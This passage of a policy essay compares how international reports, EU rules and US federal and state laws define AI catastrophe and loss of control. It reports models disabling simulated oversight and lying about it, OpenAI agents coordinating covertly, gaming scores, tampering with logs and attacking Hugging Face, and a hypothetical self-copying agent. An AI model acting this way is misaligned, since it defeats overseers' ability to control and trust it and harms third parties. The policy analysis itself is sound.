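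Some mathematical models support this argument. However, the 2025 edition points out that key models wrongly assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and that researchers can't directly observe an AI system's "goals". The models show why a capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but are little help in estimating how often training produces one.

Governments can most easily influence the requirement added in 2026, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

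Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In both 2024 and 2025, the International AI Safety Report described three views: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is unlikely but severe enough to prepare for. The report called the risk in the third view "low-likelihood" in 2024 and "modest-likelihood" in 2025. It does not give the number of experts who hold each view, so politicians who cite "the experts" on this question can choose the view that supports their position.

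### The February 2026 judgement and the incidents that followed

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems showed "early signs" of capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents still failed at longer tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The Report judged that these systems could not sustain the independent operation that a loss of control would require.

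That last judgement was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then worked for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

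Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control, and in the everyday sense they had. But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting a week, and by late August outside investigators had worked on the company's premises and published their findings. That is hard to reconcile with control being "extremely costly or impossible" to regain. The incident is better evidence about the requirements for a loss of control, since the agents could coordinate for days, were willing to interfere with oversight and had a way to reach a real target. They also seem to have acted for the sake of a test score, which is roughly what the coffee argument predicts. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

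The AI Security Institute had an incident of its own that July, when a model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project. On 2 December, two days after Burnham read from its letter in Parliament, the institute published new findings on monitoring. Developers commonly have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning so that it can block a harmful step in time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. "Alignment is not solved", the institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so developers depend even more on oversight.

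This weakens the sceptics' position, though it doesn't show that anyone is about to lose control permanently. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gave two main arguments for thinking the worst outcomes implausible: that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. By December there was evidence against relying on monitoring.

### Is the term too vague?

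Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks policymakers still lack a definition they can act on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, warn that officials may raise false alarms over minor failures, miss the early signs of a serious one, or dismiss the subject as speculation. They note that the phrase "no clear path" left it unclear whether a case where recovery was possible but very costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 wording resolves this, and the criticism may have prompted the change, since Stix was also one of the 2026 writers.

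The Apollo researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used the results to propose three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
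| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at very high cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, notably extinction | 4 |

Stix and colleagues do not think a deviation, such as an AI coding tool deleting a company's database against instructions, should count as loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would presumably be a deviation too, unless it did far more damage than it appears to have done. The eight bounded scenarios include engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure, so most of the literature that describes concrete loss of control scenarios is about disasters that humanity survives.

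The researchers meant to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph has only one scale. They acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped those four scenarios pass the filter. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so the taxonomy has no clear place for the "marginalisation" that the International AI Safety Report mentions alongside extinction.

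A broad term is still worth keeping because people who disagree about extinction can use it together. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, advised on both full editions of the report. So did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. Both can want to know whether a model resists being shut down, even if they disagree about what would happen if it succeeded. If governments had commissioned a report on "extinction risk", sceptics would have had much less reason to help write it.

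The vagueness matters little in a laboratory, where a tester can measure whether a model evades oversight without first deciding how bad the consequences would be. It matters more in an emergency plan, because a deleted database, a crippled power grid and human extinction call for very different preparations. Officials could avoid much of the confusion by saying which degree of loss of control they mean. Hinton and Narayanan could presumably both accept a plan for bounded loss of control while still disagreeing about the strict kind.

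## How US and EU official texts define catastrophe and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report could leave "extremely costly" undefined because it carries no legal penalties. Legislators have to be more precise, because a company must be able to tell whether it has to report an incident. American and European officials spoke about extreme AI risk in 2023 much as British ministers did, but the rules that followed cover injuries, property damage and reporting deadlines.

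### The EU, from a quotation to a code

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence 2023 extinction statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak quoted it. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated and proposed an expert panel like the one for climate change. Sunak made the same proposal in October, but the EU was already negotiating a law on AI when von der Leyen spoke.

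That law, the AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Act does not contain the word "extinction". Its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models is "systemic risk", which legislators explained in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, says that "international approaches" had identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the Bletchley Declaration's exact phrase. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", a smaller scale than in the warning about the whole species that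 the law's chief sponsor had quoted.

The phrase from Bletchley was too vague for a company to act on, so the European Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks. Three are mainly about people using AI for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the Code defines as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is in an appendix that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The possible causes the Code lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

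Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough to count as loss of control. The loss need not be permanent. The Code treats irreversibility as one of several features that can contribute to a systemic risk, along with speed and a tendency to trigger other risks. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, published less than six months earlier, had required that there be "no clear path" to regaining control.

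Stix and colleagues argue that today's AI models could already meet the Code's definition, because a user arguably can't reliably direct a model that cheats to get a high score when asked to solve a problem. That is a fair reading, but to guard against overreaction, the drafters added that in cases of doubt, signatories should interpret the list of risks in light of how probable and severe the harm is. The definition also describes a risk that companies must assess in advance, so a broad definition mostly means that they have to test for more things.

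### Washington, from Harris to Trump's second term

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, broadened the meaning of "existential" in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. She said that people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman threatened with deepfake images and the family of a man wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

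Harris was right that a distant danger to everyone doesn't justify ignoring people whom AI is hurting now. But she made the argument by changing the meaning of "existential". A wrongly cancelled health plan can ruin or end a life, but the remedy, an appeals process or a better algorithm, would do little about an engineered pandemic. If officials call both "existential", they need another word for risks to humanity as a whole.

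President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued two days before the Bletchley text, described active loss of control more exactly and in much plainer words. The order set reporting duties for companies training very large models. Its definition of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health included those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and ministers in Seoul took the same approach with their thresholds.

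The American text with the most alarming language was written outside the government, by Gladstone AI, a small consultancy commissioned by the State Department. In early 2024, Gladstone warned that advanced AI could in the worst case pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the department or the US government, so it is weak evidence of what American officials believed. Its definition of loss of control is also among the most demanding. It requires an AI system to become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", as quoted by Stix and colleagues.

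President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, presents AI as a race for global dominance. It also proposes research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan gives a practical reason, that the armed forces will find it hard to rely on a system nobody can predict. People worried about loss of control might want much of the same research.

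In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A policy framework in early 2026 called for overriding state laws on AI development altogether. By September 2026, when Trump posted his remark about guardrails, the White House was treating regulation as the more pressing danger, at least in public.

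### California and New York put a number on catastrophe

With no federal law on extreme risks to follow, California wrote its own. Senate Bill 53, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In the findings at the start, legislators named loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe, next to hacking and biological attacks. The operative definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is much narrower than everyday use. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results in a single incident:

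- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The third condition includes loss of control in the definition of catastrophe, but only when it comes with a great deal of harm.

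The thresholds are political choices. An earlier draft of SB 53 set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and so did New York's original bill, according to the Kiowa County Press. Existing American practice offers no obvious dollar threshold. Stix and colleagues note that in 2011 the Department of Homeland Security counted an earthquake or flood as a national-level event once direct losses passed $100 million, but set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion.

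SB 53 separately requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

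The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would be hard to classify under these categories. Unless somebody was hurt, it was not a loss-of-control incident in California's sense. The deception category fits better, because the agents tried to tamper with logs while taking a hacking test, not a test designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But lawyers could dispute whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

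New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was broader at first. Its original text, from the New York State Senate, treated the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it, and complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 largely copied California's definitions, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

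The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds as California, 50 people and $1 billion, and the same requirement that a loss of control cause injury. Its finding about catastrophic risks is a shorter version of California's that omits the examples, including loss of control. New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report safety incidents, instead of 15 days, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the federal government intervenes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls both state laws potential "prime targets" for a federal challenge.

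### The bill that would count almost any disobedience

On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that takes almost the opposite approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists seven alternative conditions for a "loss-of-control scenario", none of which requires a minimum amount of damage. An AI system meets the definition if it behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. This would cover a shop's chatbot that offers a refund against its owner's instructions as well as a system that resists being shut down.

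The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss-of-control scenarios. A loose definition does less harm here than in a criminal law, because developers would be fined for avoiding the tests, not for failing them. But nearly every system disobeys an instruction now and then, so Congress would learn very little from a finding that loss of control was likely unless the department also recorded how serious each case was.

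The senators also used language that the White House avoids. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and would develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill does not define "existential". By June 2026 the Senate had only referred it to the Commerce Committee, on the day the senators introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Congress as a whole has therefore not adopted the language.

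### One escaped agent, several answers

Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model copies itself, including its weights, from its developer's computers to rented servers abroad without being told to. It runs there for three weeks, breaking into company networks to get more computing power and corrupting files. Engineers then find and shut down every copy. Nobody has been killed or hurt, but the damage comes to $2 billion.

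| Text | Catastrophic? | Loss of control? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Yes, if more than $1 billion is property damage from a single incident | Not as a separate reportable incident, because nobody was hurt | Which losses count as property damage, and whether three weeks of break-ins are one incident |
| Amended RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
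| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, not passed | Sets no threshold | Yes, and it would be without the damage | Very little |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Uses "systemic risk" instead, with no figure | Yes, for as long as people could not reliably stop the agent | How unreliable control must be |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Sets no threshold | Only if there was no clear path to regaining control | Whether engineers knew how to find the copies |
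| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Sets no threshold | Only if regaining control was extremely costly | Whether damage done by the agent counts as a cost of regaining control |

The same case counts as a catastrophe but not a loss-of-control incident in California, while under the Code it counts as a loss of control and there is no category for catastrophe. A journalist who wrote that officials had confirmed a "catastrophic loss of control" would be combining terms from two texts that classify the case differently. The case would not meet the Gladstone definition, because people eventually contained the agent.

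Under California's law, the answer depends on what makes up the $2 billion. The law covers "tangible or intangible" property, so corrupted data probably counts, but a fall in the victims' share prices does not because legislators excluded lost equity value. It is less clear whether lost sales and engineers' overtime count. The earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered them more easily than the final wording. If $1.2 billion of the total were lost sales, the developer could argue that there had been no catastrophe.

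The definitions also affect when governments find out. The Code counts "self-exfiltration", a model removing its own weights from secure storage, as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that had signed the Code would therefore have to report the escape within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the European authorities could be looking for the agent while it was still running. In California, the developer might not have to report the escape until someone was injured or the damage passed a billion dollars, unless the agent had deceived the developer while escaping. Under New York's original text, the escape could have counted as a reportable incident on the first day.

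SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the escape of a model's weights if it damages property. The chapter protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. A developer would therefore employ protected staff to watch for such an escape, without necessarily having to report it to the state.

### What a threshold is for, and what it hides

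The differences partly reflect a disagreement about whether losing control of an AI is a harm in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes two positions. One treats loss of control as something to prevent, whatever follows. The other, more common view treats it as a hazardous state, like a car whose brakes have failed, that may later lead to harm. California and New York mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, while the Code calls for reports of loss of control itself.

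"Extinction" would not work as a legal trigger on either view. If a law punished developers for creating a "significant risk of human extinction", a prosecutor would have to prove how likely a particular model was to kill everyone, and the defence could call a respected scientist who put the chance at zero. There are no past cases to compare. A court could not wait for the event either, because nobody would be left to file reports, pay fines or receive damages. A law can instead use a trigger that people can check beforehand, such as a model evading oversight in tests, or a smaller harm that may give warning of a larger one.

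After an incident, insurers and accountants can estimate the property damage from invoices and repair bills and compare it with the billion-dollar threshold. But a developer in California must judge beforehand whether a billion-dollar incident is "foreseeable and material", and the law gives no probability for that. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes the related complaint that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

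SB 53 covers extinction without naming it, because its definition includes events that kill more than 50 people. But the deaths must result from a single incident in which a model does one of the things the law lists. A passive loss of control is gradual and might never produce such an incident, even if the outcome were catastrophic.

The law makes no distinctions above the threshold. A model that might cause a $1.1 billion data loss and a model that might end humanity pose the same "catastrophic risk", and their developers face the same deadlines and maximum fine. In the estimates that Stix and colleagues used, extinction would cost about $550 trillion, or 550,000 times California's threshold, and many people would say that even this badly understates the difference. A developer could truthfully report that it had assessed catastrophic risk even if it had concentrated on data loss and barely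 considered extinction.

Legislators could address this by setting a second, much higher tier with stricter duties, such as outside testing before a company trains a more capable model. SB 53 instead lets companies set their own tiers in their safety frameworks. It also requires California's Department of Technology to review every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are out of date. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.
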